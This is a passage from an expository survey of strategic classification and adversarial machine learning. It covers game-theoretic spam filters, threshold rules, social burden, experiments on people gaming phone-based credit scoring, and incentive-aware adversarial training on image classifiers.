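Dalvi and colleagues' filter blocks the disguises that spammers would use against an ordinary filter, so a spammer who knows about it can get through by sending the advertisement undisguised. The provider can avoid this by assuming, when it chooses a filter, that spammers will see the filter and respond. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move first and the other responds. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) works out such a game for spam filters.

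They rejected two alternatives. The first, a zero-sum game, assumes that attackers want to cause as many errors as possible, which is too pessimistic because spammers and fraudsters want money. In the second, both sides move at once and the provider plays a Nash equilibrium. This is safe only if the game has a single equilibrium, the spammer plays it too, and the spammer knows nothing about the filter when writing the spam. The last condition fails if spammers can send themselves test messages.

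In Brückner and Scheffer's game, one player stands for everyone who sends email, honest or not. Once the provider has published a filter f, this player turns each past message xᵢ into a new version ẋᵢ so as to minimise

Σ cᵢ · ℓ(f(ẋᵢ), yᵢ) + (ρ/2n) · Σ ‖ẋᵢ − xᵢ‖².

The first sum measures the senders' loss from the filter's decisions, where cᵢ is the importance of message i out of n. The second penalizes changes to the messages by the squared distance between the old and new features, and ρ sets how large the penalty is. The provider looks for the filter with the lowest loss after the senders have responded.

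With squared distance, each further unit of change is penalised more than the last. The attacker can therefore lower a linear filter's score with the smallest penalty by changing every feature a little, in proportion to its weight. In Lowd and Meek's model, every unit carried the same penalty, and the attacker changed only one feature. Each message's response can then be described by a single number, how far it moves in that direction. Problems with one optimisation inside another are generally hard, even when everything in them is linear. This simplification lets standard software find a good filter, though not necessarily the best one. The method requires every combination of feature values to correspond to a possible message, which isn't quite true of word counts because they can't be negative.

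### A published rule and people who want to pass it

Most later work uses a version of the game in *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). Strategic classification means learning a classifier on the assumption that people will respond to it in their own interest, even though responding takes money or effort. The paper begins with the example of school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child will do at school, so a school might use it to choose students. Once parents find out, they can fill the attic with books that nobody reads. Keeping the rule secret may not prevent this, because rules leak, outsiders can work them out from past decisions, and the law sometimes requires disclosure.

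The players are called Jury and Contestant. The jury publishes a classifier f, which gives +1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject". A contestant with features x then presents whichever y maximises

f(y) − c(x, y),

where c is the cost of change, written W in the earlier formula. Acceptance instead of rejection raises the first term from −1 to +1, so it is worth 2. A contestant whom the rule already accepts does nothing. Anyone else finds the cheapest y that the rule accepts and moves there if the cost is below 2. At a cost of exactly 2 there is nothing to gain, and Hardt and colleagues assume that the contestant stays put. The number 2 is only a choice of units. A spammer who values delivery at 20 fits the same model if we divide all the costs by 10.

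The jury's score is the share of contestants whose final result matches the label they deserved before they changed anything:

P[h(x) = f(Δ(x))],

where h(x) is the correct label and Δ(x) is the contestant's best response. The model thus treats every change as cosmetic. That is right for unread books, but a child who reads them has really changed, and a later section covers such cases.

### Why the problem reduces to one threshold

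The jury could in principle publish any of an enormous number of rules. Hardt and colleagues found that the choice becomes simple when the cost is separable, which means that it has the form

c(x, y) = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)).

In the simplest case, c₁ and c₂ are the same function, which gives the price of being in a given state. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books, and going from 100 to 50 costs nothing.

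With such costs, the only thing about a rule that matters is the cheapest state it accepts. Suppose a school perversely accepts households with exactly 200 books and rejects those with more. A family with 300 can give 100 away for free, so the school might as well accept everyone with at least 200. The same argument works for any rule. If s is the value of c₂ at the cheapest accepted state, the jury can replace the rule with "accept every y with c₂(y) ≥ s", and exactly the same people will end up accepted, namely those with

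c₁(x) > s − 2.

However many features there are, the jury has only one number to choose.

Suppose a website scores its users, and raising a score from x to y costs max(0, y − x). Spammers have scores of 0, 1.5 and 2.5, and honest users have scores of 3, 4 and 5. If nobody changed their score, accepting everyone with a score of at least 3 would separate the two groups perfectly. Once users respond to this rule, the spammers at 2.5 and 1.5 raise their scores to 3, at costs of 0.5 and 1.5, and are accepted. The spammer at 0 stays out because the cost of reaching 3 is more than acceptance is worth.

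Hardt and colleagues' algorithm calculates c₁ for each labelled example and adds 2 to get a candidate threshold, the point at which moving stops being worthwhile for that person. For each candidate, and for the option of rejecting everybody, it counts the errors that would remain after everyone had responded, then publishes the threshold with the fewest. No other thresholds need checking, because the error count changes only at these points. The table shows the six candidates and the original threshold of 3.

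| Accept from | Spammers let in | Honest users kept out | Average cost for an honest user to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The threshold of 4.5 makes no errors. The spammer at 2.5 would have to pay exactly 2 and so stays put. (Hardt and colleagues' proof avoids ties like this by assuming that no change costs exactly 2, and a cautious website would set its threshold slightly above 4.5.)

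Given enough examples, the algorithm comes as close as desired to the highest accuracy any rule could achieve against people who respond. This holds even if the correct labels follow a pattern too complicated for any efficient algorithm to learn. Contestants can erase any difference that takes no effort to erase, so the jury can ignore it without losing accuracy. That highest accuracy may still be low, however. If there were also an honest user at 2, no threshold could admit that user without admitting the spammer at 2.5.

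### What honest users pay

When the website raises its threshold from 3 to 4.5, the honest user at 3 has to move up by 1.5 to qualify, and the one at 4 has to move up by 0.5. The old rule accepted both as they were. Now either of them will be rejected if they don't know about the rule or think that honest people needn't worry about it. With a spam filter, the honest user might be a small shop that has to keep the word "free" out of its newsletter.

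None of this affects the jury's score, which counts only accuracy. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, discuss a measure that does count it, called social burden, from a 2019 paper on the social cost of strategic classification. It is the least that people who deserve acceptance must pay to get it:

burden(f) = average, over x with h(x) = +1, of min c(x, y) over all y with f(y) = +1.

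The last column of the table gives this average. It includes costs above 2, which an honest user would refuse to pay.

With separable costs, the jury can change only the threshold, and a higher threshold is never easier to reach. A jury that tightens its rule against spammers therefore also makes acceptance harder for honest people, and it can burden some of them more than others. If the honest user at 3 belongs to a group for whom every change costs twice as much, reaching 4.5 costs 3, and the user gives up. The rule then rejects someone who deserved acceptance because that person had less money or time than the others.

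Levanon and Rosenfeld give an example in which a perfectly accurate rule makes acceptance almost worthless. Suppose an honest user starts at 0.01 and a spammer at −0.01, and the rule accepts anyone at 2 or above. The honest user moves 1.99 to be accepted, which reduces their payoff from 1 to −0.99. The spammer doesn't move, is rejected, and gets −1.

Equally accurate rules can still impose different burdens. In the website example, any threshold from 4.5 to just under 5 classifies everyone correctly, but the average burden rises from 0.67 at 4.5 to almost 1 just below 5, so the website should choose 4.5. Levanon and Rosenfeld apply this idea to ordinary training by adding a penalty proportional to the burden. On data about credit-card defaults, a mild penalty lowered the burden considerably with little or no loss of accuracy.

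### When the costs are not separable

The difficulty of changing an input often can't be measured on one scale. For instance, if a change gets harder the further it moves the input in any direction, each person can easily imitate only those who are already similar. Accepting one more kind of input then helps everyone whose input is close to it, honest or not, so the jury has to weigh many overlapping effects.

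Hardt and colleagues prove that getting close to the best possible accuracy is NP-hard for general cost functions, even when the costs behave like distances and the jury knows everybody's correct label. Their proof needs only two costs for changing an input, 1.5, which is low enough that people will make the change, and 2.5, which is too high. Each honest person can switch to any of several inputs, and accepting any one of those inputs also lets in two groups of dishonest people. The jury gains more accuracy than it loses only if it can accept a set of inputs that covers all the honest people while letting in the same few dishonest groups over and over. Finding such a set would solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem about whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once.

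A cost function that is the minimum of k separable ones falls between the two extremes. It applies when people can improve their position by any of k different routes. The jury then sets a threshold for each route and accepts only those who pass all of them. The running time grows roughly as mᵏ for m examples. With 1,000 examples, there are about a million combinations of thresholds for two routes and 10¹⁵ for five.

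### Review spam on a Brazilian website

Hardt and colleagues tried their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian site where people recommend local places. Half of the reviews were spam. They used the 15 most informative of 60 features and set the costs by hand, counting mainly the revenue that a spammer would lose. Removing a web link or a phone number got a cost of 1 because the advertisement is of little use without it. Gaining followers also cost 1. Adding words or capital letters cost 0.1. (Each feature was on a scale where one unit is its standard deviation.)

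Costs like these, with a fixed amount per unit of each feature, are separable. The best rule then adds up the costs of all the features and applies a threshold to the total, so each feature's weight in the filter is its cost per unit. The number of followers gets ten times the weight of the number of words, however well each predicted spam in the past. The training data determine only the threshold. A filter built this way relies little on surface features, provided that whoever set the costs knew which features were easy to change.

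Hardt and colleagues compared their filter with a linear support vector machine trained without accounting for gaming. They deliberately gave their filter the wrong cost function, with random errors in its coefficients and without a squared-distance term that was part of the true cost. The filter still did better than the support vector machine once spammers gamed even slightly. Mixing the support vector machine's weights into the assumed cost function often gave a better compromise between accuracy and resistance to gaming. They used real reviews but simulated the spammers' responses.

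Levanon and Rosenfeld repeated the experiment and got weaker results for the one-threshold method. A filter that ignored gaming classified 81 per cent of cases correctly when nobody gamed it and about 54 per cent when people did, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm reached about 69 per cent when the true costs were almost exactly the linear ones it assumed, but its accuracy quickly fell to 50 per cent as the squared-distance part of the cost grew.

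Purely linear costs are also fragile because everyone can get past the filter at zero cost unless its weights exactly match the true costs. Suppose two features each cost 1 per unit to raise, lowering one by a unit cancels the cost of raising the other by a unit, and the filter gives them weights of 1 and 1.1. A spammer who lowers the first by 100 and raises the second by 100 gains 10 points at no net cost. Both tests therefore included some squared distance in the true cost.

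Levanon and Rosenfeld's own method doesn't need separable costs. It looks for the classifier f that achieves

min over f of Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(Δ_f(xᵢ))),

where Δ_f(xᵢ) is person i's best response to f. The classifier appears twice because it affects both what people send and how it judges what they send. This is like the objective in adversarial training, with a best response in place of the most damaging change. The difference matters most for honest users. Adversarial training assumes that their inputs change so as to get them rejected, while here they try to be accepted, which helps the classifier.

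The best response is hard to train on because a slight change in the classifier can abruptly change whether a person moves. Levanon and Rosenfeld replace it with a smooth approximation, so the training program can calculate how a small change in the weights would alter people's responses. With the right cost function, their filter classified about 80 per cent of the reviews correctly under gaming, nearly as many as the ordinary filter did without gaming. Their method also came close to the ungamed accuracy on data about credit, card fraud and companies in financial distress.

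In all these tests, simulated people responded according to the same cost function that the method used in training. The results show that a defender who knows this function can recover almost all the lost accuracy by anticipating gaming. The next section covers how a defender might learn it.

Sometimes the defender can instead change how hard it is for people to alter their inputs. A bank that judges loan applicants by how many credit cards they have may also issue cards itself, and can make them harder or easier to get. In an artificial example, Levanon and Rosenfeld's method reached 72 per cent accuracy when this difficulty was fixed and 97 per cent when it could adjust the difficulty along with the classifier.

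### How many examples the jury needs

Learning theory measures the flexibility of a class of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of points to which the class can give every possible combination of labels. Rules of the form "accept from s upward" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can accept or reject any single point but can't accept the lower of two points and reject the higher. A more flexible class can fit more accidental patterns in the training data, so it needs more examples.

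Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2021), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, define the strategic VC dimension in the same way, except that they look at the decisions people get after responding. If this dimension is d, a jury that minimises errors after responses needs at most

C · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

examples to come within ε of the lowest error rate in its class, with probability at least 1 − δ. C is a fixed constant. Halving the permitted gap ε quadruples the number of examples, while doubling d at most doubles it.

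In the website example, the strategic VC dimension is 1 for any class of rules that can both admit and exclude someone. Even if the website published a neural network as its rule, a network that let in the user at 1.5 would also let in the user at 2.5, who can reach the same places more easily. With separable costs, the dimension is at most 2 for any class of rules. It can reach 2 when some people want the opposite result from others. Sundaram and colleagues mention the early rules for COVID-19 testing, when some people on low incomes without paid leave preferred not to qualify for a test. A small dimension means that the jury can find its best rule from few examples, though that rule may still be inaccurate.

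For linear classifiers, when the same distance measures everyone's effort to change their features, the dimension is the number of features plus one, just as it is without gaming. A filter with 15 features has a dimension of 16 either way. If the distance measure can differ from person to person, the dimension can be infinite with only two features, and then no number of examples guarantees a good result. The proof gives each person a specially designed set of directions in which change is easy, so that for every possible combination of decisions, there is a line that produces it. No real person's effort follows such a pattern, but effort does differ between people, and the formula gives no guarantee without some limit on how it differs.

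The worst-case attacker can be modeled in the same framework as a population in which everyone wants the wrong label. For linear classifiers, such a population is easier to handle than some less hostile ones. When a perfect linear rule exists and distance is measured the same way for everyone, Sundaram and colleagues show how to find such a rule efficiently if the people who should be rejected want acceptance at least as much as everyone else does. This condition includes Hardt and colleagues' game, where everyone wants acceptance equally. Finding such a rule is NP-hard when preferences are arbitrary.

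These results assume that the jury trains on unaltered examples and knows the cost of every change. A mail provider's archive already contains messages with disguises that worked against earlier filters, so even a large archive may hold few of the unaltered examples that the formula counts.

### Classifiers with curved boundaries

Most work on strategic classification uses linear classifiers, for which the best response is easy to calculate when the cost depends on straight-line distance. A person moves straight to the boundary if it is close enough and otherwise stays put. A neural network's boundary can be curved and disconnected, and there is no formula for the nearest accepted point. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2025), in *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers*, point out a flaw in the usual approximation, which replaces the accept-or-reject decision with the network's score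 and has people maximise score minus cost. Some simulated people then move well past the boundary, incurring unnecessary cost, while others stay where they are although they could have been accepted.

Geary and colleagues return to what the person wants, which is to find the z that minimises

c(x, z), subject to h(z) ≥ 0 and c(x, z) < 2,

where h(z) is the network's score and a score of 0 or more means acceptance. Their program searches for z while raising the penalty for any condition that z violates. It then checks the result, and leaves the person at x if z fails to get in or costs too much. Because of this check, every successful response it finds is one that a real person could use, but it may miss others.

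A small neural network tested on loan data classified 73.6 per cent of unaltered applications correctly, and 50.0 per cent once applicants changed them in response to the classifier. After training against the simulated responses, it got 62.5 per cent of unaltered applications and 54.3 per cent of altered ones right. The training therefore lowered accuracy on unaltered applications by 11 points and raised it on altered ones by about 4. If a random share of applicants respond, the training improves overall accuracy only when that share is above roughly 70 per cent.

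The 2025 method works out people's responses, updates the network as if those responses were fixed, and repeats. A later version, in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2026), also calculates how the responses will shift when the network's weights change, as Levanon and Rosenfeld had done for simpler classifiers. Across nine datasets, the later version had the highest accuracy under gaming on six, tied on one and lost on two, though three of its six leads were within the margin of error. On data about bank customers, it got 85.5 per cent right, compared with 80.8 per cent for ordinary training. On data about mobile phones, it got 64.5 per cent, far below the 86.0 per cent of the simpler method that treats responses as fixed.

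Simulating people's responses more accurately also reveals more gaming of undefended networks. The usual approximation showed that 0.4 per cent of the bank customers could change the network's decision, while the new calculation showed that 12.8 per cent could. For the mobile-phone data, the figures were 0 and 28.8 per cent. The new calculation revealed more gaming on eight of the nine datasets. Researchers who test a strategic classifier with a poor approximation of the best response can therefore overestimate its robustness, as others did when they tested adversarial defences with weak attacks.

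### Telling people only part of the rule

Hardt and colleagues' jury publishes its whole rule. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, ask whether it should, when regulations require it to reveal something but not everything. Their jury announces a set Γ of possible rules, one of which is the real one, and gives no probabilities. This differs from the random mixtures in the previous section, where people know the odds and the jury draws afresh for each decision. Hikri and Rosenfeld assume that people plan for the worst case, so they choose the y that maximises

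min over f in Γ of f(y) − α · c(x, y),

where α sets how much costs matter. People pay for a change only if it gets them past every rule in the set.

A firm might announce that its job interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, without saying which. Applicants who are good at both don't need to prepare. Those who are good at only one would have to study the other, and some will decide it isn't worth the effort.

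In the website example, suppose the real threshold is 3 but the website reveals only that it lies between 3 and 4.5. A spammer who wants to be certain of passing has to reach 4.5. None of the three spammers finds that worthwhile, so they stay put and the real threshold keeps them out. The honest users at 3 and 4 already pass, but if they also plan for the worst, they move up by 1.5 and 0.5 unnecessarily.

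Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that uncertainty about the threshold alone can't raise accuracy above what the best linear rule would achieve if nobody gamed. Uncertainty about the weights can raise it above that limit, because the inputs that pass several linear rules at once form a region with corners. People respond as though the boundary were bent, which gives the jury some of the benefits of a more complex classifier. On artificial data designed to show this, the jury got 88.4 per cent right when it disclosed its rule, 94.5 per cent with two possible rules and 99.2 per cent with three.

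More ambiguity isn't always better. In another artificial test, social burden first fell as the number of possible rules grew, then rose moderately. A further test used survey data from Alabama to predict whether someone had a job, again with simulated responses. The jury could announce a range for each weight. As the regulator allowed wider ranges, accuracy rose and then levelled off, and the jury stopped using the extra freedom. When a classifier was trained for full disclosure and made vague afterwards, accuracy soon fell to 50 per cent.

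The method depends on people preferring a larger change that is sure to work over a smaller one that might not. That may be true of someone preparing for a job interview, who gets one attempt. But a spammer at 2.5 on the website can move to 3 and see whether that is enough. Spammers can also send test messages until one arrives, as Lowd and Meek's attacker did, and once they have found the real threshold, the announced range no longer deters them.

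## Estimating what attackers want, and the cost of guessing wrong

The methods in the last two sections all need numbers for what attackers gain and what each change costs them. In nearly every test, the simulated attackers used the same numbers as the defender. A real defender has to estimate these numbers, most directly by paying people to change their behaviour and recording how much they change it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, did this with 1,557 people in Nairobi. As far as they know, theirs was the first test with real people of a decision rule that anticipates gaming.

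The researchers modelled the experiment on digital credit, in which lenders judge applicants by their phone use. At the time, about 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. One fraudster had spent months using 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a day. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that recorded over 1,000 measures of phone use and paid people according to its predictions about them.

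### Paying people to change one habit

In some weeks, participants received a flat payment regardless of how they used their phones, so these weeks showed their natural behaviour. In other weeks, the app paid them for one behaviour at a random rate, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. A few rates were negative, so each call or text reduced the payment. Because the rates were random, any systematic difference in behaviour between people on high and low rates was due to the rates themselves.

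Suppose someone would naturally make x⁰ calls a week and makes x instead. The model gives this person a net gain of

βx − (c/2)(x − x⁰)²,

where β is the payment per call and c sets the cost of change. Each extra call takes more effort than the last, and the person stops when the next one would cost as much as it pays. That happens at

x = x⁰ + β/c.

The cost c is therefore the payment divided by the change it produces. If 4 cents a call leads to 8 extra calls, c is 0.5. Behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the payment, as the formula implies, but people responded less to penalties than to rewards.

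The estimated cost was about 0.035 for outgoing texts, 0.48 for outgoing calls, and 1.11 for incoming calls, which depend on other people. An extra cent therefore buys about 29 outgoing texts or two outgoing calls. Simple counts were easier to change than measures such as how much someone's texting varies from day to day. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found a given change twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

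Paying for one behaviour sometimes changed another. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, people also sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. Most of these side effects were too uncertain to use, so the final model set them to zero.

### A rule that expects to be gamed

With several behaviours, x and β become lists and Cᵢ is a table of person i's costs. Let yᵢ be the payment that person i ought to receive, given their income, for instance. The robust rule pays α + β·x, with α and β chosen to minimise the average of

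[yᵢ − α − β·(xᵢ⁰ + Cᵢ⁻¹β)]².

The term Cᵢ⁻¹β is the person's response to the rule. Ordinary regression omits this term, which is equivalent to assuming that nobody will change their behavior in response to the rule.

If everyone responds equally, gaming doesn't make the rule less accurate. For example, if each person makes two extra calls, the rule can lower the constant α by the value of two calls and still pay everybody correctly. But if some people add one call and others three, the rule can't distinguish a person who naturally calls a lot from one who is good at gaming. Each person's gaming ability is unknown during training, so the training program averages over many possible levels. This reduces the weight on behaviours that are easy to change, where people differ most. Björkegren and colleagues found that much of the benefit came from allowing for these differences. Their estimate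 of how widely people differ was partly a judgement, because they initially set it high enough that the robust rule would differ noticeably from the standard one in simulations.

The standard rule was LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors. Both rules used at most three behaviours so that participants could follow them. These are the two rules for guessing income, in cents per action:

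| Behaviour | Estimated cost | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing calls | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Outgoing texts | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Incoming texts | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |

The robust rule keeps most of the weight on calls but cuts the weight on outgoing texts by almost three-quarters. Given the estimated costs, an average person would send about 11 fewer texts a week in response to the standard rule and about three fewer in response to the robust one.

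### What it cost to disclose the rule

In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people who used their phones like a high earner, or like someone with one of seven other characteristics, such as intelligence. Some participants saw only the target, while others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn. The table gives the typical error in the payments (the root mean squared error, in dollars) over all eight characteristics.

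| Situation | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive to game | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Incentive, rule hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Incentive, rule disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |
| Model's forecast for disclosure | 7.78 | 4.02 |

Disclosure increased the standard rule's error by 23 per cent and the robust rule's error by about 11 per cent. The disclosed robust rule's error was 9.3 per cent higher than the hidden standard rule's. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the study, put this figure at about 8 per cent but covered only three characteristics. The difference between the two disclosed rules is statistically significant over all eight characteristics (p = 0.021), but not for income alone.

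A lender could estimate the cost of disclosing its rule before revealing anything. Using only data from the first stage, in which the app paid for single behaviours, the model predicted that disclosing the robust rule would cost 9.8 per cent.

The robust rule's advantage might be smaller elsewhere. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) say they chose which characteristics to predict partly by whether the standard and robust rules differed enough, which favours cases where gaming matters. Phone use also explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income, which lowers the typical error by less than 2 per cent compared with paying everyone the same. Disclosure raised the standard income rule's error by almost 4 per cent, so it may have cancelled that entire gain.

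### People who respond badly

The forecasts in the last row assume that everyone makes their best response. For the standard rule, the forecast was an error of $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64, so participants did much less damage than they would have by responding optimally. When they didn't know the formula, only 38.5 per cent of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction that the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4 per cent when they could see it. High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts, but people who were told only to act like high earners tended, if anything, to do the opposite.

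The model overestimated how much people would game but still produced the better rule. Expecting too much gaming makes a rule more cautious than it needs to be, but here the extra caution added little error. The robust rule's error was only 8 cents higher than the standard rule's when nobody had a reason to game, and it was 51 cents lower when people knew the formula.

### Cheaper estimates and wrong ones

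Few organisations can run an experiment like this for every decision they automate. Björkegren and colleagues also asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The correlation between the guessed and measured costs was only 0.30. The respondents thought changing the number of outgoing calls was about 1.4 times as costly as changing the number of texts, but in the experiment it was about 14 times as costly. A rule built on the guesses still gave about four-fifths of the improvement that the measured costs did in simulations for income. For intelligence, the guesses gave no improvement, and the measured costs hardly helped either.

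The 2020 version tested the effect of assuming the wrong costs, using a simulation designed to show how badly ordinary regression can fail. Once people responded, the average squared error was 3,961 for ordinary regression and 1.9 for the robust rule with the correct costs. When the assumed costs were twice the true ones and ignored all side effects between behaviours, the robust rule's error was 10.8. Two rounds of retraining on people's actual responses reduced it to 2.5, so the rough estimate was a good starting point.

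In both cases the assumed costs at least had the right general form. In Levanon and Rosenfeld's test on review spam, accuracy fell to that of guessing when the assumed form was wrong.

### How criminals differ from paid participants

The participants could earn at most about $10 a week, and they changed their habits by hand on their own phones. The fraudster with the 30 SIM cards could spend months on the problem because the reward was thousands of times larger. A professional can also write software to make the calls or send the texts, which greatly changes how much effort each behaviour takes. Björkegren and colleagues tried to make participants more like professionals by holding focus groups on the most effective ways to change each behaviour and discussing such methods with every participant when they joined. They compare this to hiring friendly hackers to look for weaknesses.

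Criminals also select themselves, and those who take up fraud are likely to be the people who find gaming the app unusually easy. A defence based on the average difficulty for a random sample of phone owners would underestimate them. Ignoring fear of punishment would have the opposite effect, because the participants had permission to game the app, while a fraudster risks arrest or at least a closed account.

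A mail provider can't enrol spammers in a study, but it could change its filter at random and see how spam changes. Björkegren and colleagues describe a version of their estimator for cases where people are already gaming a rule. It still needs random variation in how much the rule rewards each behaviour, and people must know about that variation to respond to it. Spammers who don't know which version of a filter they face will respond to some mixture of the versions. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about loan applicants who improve their scores when they get the chance than about organised attackers.

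### Narrowing what the attacker might want

Even a defender who knows nothing about costs may know something about what attackers want. Adversarial training does not use this knowledge and guards against every possible error. Ehrenberg and colleagues measured the resulting loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures with a ResNet-18 network. The network classified 93.1 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly after ordinary training, but only 79.8 per cent after adversarial training.

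Their alternative limits what the attacker wants but leaves the perturbation set Δ as it is. The attacker's utility u(y, y′) is 1 if the attacker gains when a picture of class y receives the label y′, and 0 if not. The defender lists the utilities that seem possible in an incentive uncertainty set U, then looks for the classifier f that achieves

min over f of max over u in U of E[ℓ(y, f(x + δᵤ))],

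where δᵤ is the change in Δ that is best for an attacker with utility u. If U contains every possible utility, this is the minimax objective of adversarial training. If U contains only an attacker who wants nothing, it is ordinary training. Ehrenberg and colleagues call everything in between strategic training.

CIFAR-10 has six classes of animals and four of vehicles. Suppose the defender believes that attackers gain only when the network confuses an animal with a vehicle. For a picture of a dog, the training program looks for small changes that make the network classify it as a truck, ship, car or plane, and ignores changes that make the network classify it as a cat. The program doesn't have to check every utility in U, because a network that withstands an attacker who wants all the errors between animals and vehicles also withstands one who wants only some of them.

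These are the percentages that ResNet-18 classified correctly:

| Training | Unaltered pictures | Attacker wants animal–vehicle errors | Attacker wants errors within animals or within vehicles | Attacker wants any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 79.8 | 67.4 | 49.6 | 45.5 |
| Strategic, for animal–vehicle errors | 85.1 | 73.4 | – | 33.4 |
| Strategic, for errors within a group | 78.9 | – | 52.5 | 40.7 |

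Training against errors that confuse animals with vehicles regained 5.3 of the 13.3 points of accuracy that adversarial training had lost on unaltered pictures, and gave 6 points more protection against the expected attacker. Training against errors within a group, such as labelling a dog as a cat, regained none of that accuracy and improved protection by about 3 points. Small changes to a picture mostly cause errors within a group, so a defender who has to prevent those errors must prevent most of the errors that adversarial training already targets.

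Strategic training helped more when the defender knew more exactly what the attackers wanted. In another experiment, each attacker wanted a single wrong label for each class, and the defender knew which. The strategically trained networks averaged 90.6 per cent accuracy on unaltered pictures, close to the result of ordinary training. Under attack, they got 76.6 per cent right, compared with 68.6 per cent for the adversarially trained network.

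The same method worked on German road signs, but part of the reported gain came from the training settings. Against attackers who wanted to confuse signs of the same shape, accuracy was 64.9 per cent with strategic training and 55.4 per cent with adversarial training. However, Ehrenberg and colleagues had processed 32 pictures at a time for strategic training and 64 for adversarial training, having found that each method worked better that way. When both used 64, accuracy with strategic training was 57.0 per cent. Against attackers who wanted to confuse signs of different shapes, most of the gain remained, with accuracy of 78.4 per cent for strategic training and 73.0 per cent for adversarial training.

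### When the assumed incentives are wrong

The last column of the table shows what happens when the defender expected an attacker with narrower aims than the real one. Against an attacker who gains from any error, the network trained for animal–vehicle errors got 33.4 per cent right, 12.1 percentage points less than the adversarially trained network. The other strategic network lost 4.8 points.

An attacker who knows which errors the defender has ignored can do more damage. Ehrenberg and colleagues tested this on VGG, a different type of network. After training it for animal–vehicle errors, they attacked it with changes aimed at errors within each group, and it got 23.8 per cent right, compared with 46.4 per cent for the adversarially trained version. The gap was smaller when they trained for errors within each group and attacked with animal–vehicle errors, at 48.5 against 56.8 per cent.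 Ignoring the easy errors within groups was therefore more dangerous than ignoring the difficult ones between them, although strategic training left neither completely undefended.

A defender can hedge by training mostly on the expected attacker and partly on others. In tests with single-target attackers, strategic training still beat adversarial training when the guess was right, even when 80 per cent of the training was on other attackers. More hedging reduced the loss when the guess was wrong, but hedged training never did as well as adversarial training against the worst unexpected attacker.

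Whether strategic training is worthwhile depends on how sure the defender is of the attacker's goal and how many inputs are attacks. For example, the ResNet-18 network trained for animal–vehicle errors might face an attacker who wants those errors or one who wants any error at all. If every picture is an attack, the defender gains 6.0 points when right and loses 12.1 when wrong, so strategic training is better only if the guess is right more than about two-thirds of the time. If half the pictures are unaltered, the defender also gains 5.3 points on those, which reduces the required probability to about 38 per cent. The threshold would rise again if a successful attack did more harm than an ordinary mistake.

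### Putting probabilities on attackers

The incentive uncertainty set contains the possible attackers but, unlike that calculation, no probabilities for them. Adversarial risk analysis adds the probabilities, as in Naveiro and colleagues' spam filter, which simulated a range of possible spammers. The defender then chooses the classifier with the highest average utility over the simulated attackers. Ehrenberg and colleagues note that strategic training can also use an average over attackers instead of the worst attacker in U.

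Suppose a mail provider loses 3 units to false positives if it checks every picture for hidden text. If it doesn't check, it loses 10 units if spammers use pictures and nothing if they don't. A provider that prepares for the worst will always check. One that uses probabilities will check only if it thinks the chance of picture spam is above 30 per cent. The second provider does better on average if its probabilities are about right, but it has no guarantee against losing 10 units to a particular spammer.

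The provider can revise its probabilities after seeing attacks, using Bayes' rule:

P(type | attack) ∝ P(attack | type) · P(type).

Suppose small spammers earn 2 units from a delivered advertisement and large ones earn 10, and the provider thinks each type equally likely. Misspelling a word costs 1 unit and putting the text in a picture costs 5. While misspellings get through, both types use them, so the provider can't tell which type sent a misspelled advertisement. Once the filter blocks misspellings, only large spammers can profit from pictures, so the provider can infer that picture spam came from a large spammer.

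That last inference is too confident if spammers sometimes make mistakes, as the people in Nairobi did. If small spammers send pictures 10 per cent of the time despite the loss, and large ones 90 per cent of the time, one picture raises the probability of a large spammer from 50 to 90 per cent rather than to 100. The starting probabilities need the same caution, because if the provider gives a type of attacker a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it.

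### What attacks reveal about the attacker

Ehrenberg and colleagues also tried to work out from past attacks which errors an attacker wanted. They simulated attackers on CIFAR-10 who wanted one, two or three particular wrong labels for each class. Every attack on an undefended network succeeded, so the network's wrong answers showed exactly which labels the attackers wanted.

An adversarially trained network's errors revealed less about the attacker's aim, because many attacks failed and some errors were unrelated to it. When the attacker wanted one wrong label per class, only 54.2 per cent of the wrong answers matched that label. Taking the most common wrong answer for each class still identified 90 per cent of the attacker's targets. With three targets per class, the same approach identified 76.7 per cent, because the attacker usually succeeded with the easiest targets and the others seldom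 appeared. A well-defended target therefore produces little evidence that attackers want it. If a defender mistook this for a lack of interest and removed the protection, attacks on that target might soon start to succeed.

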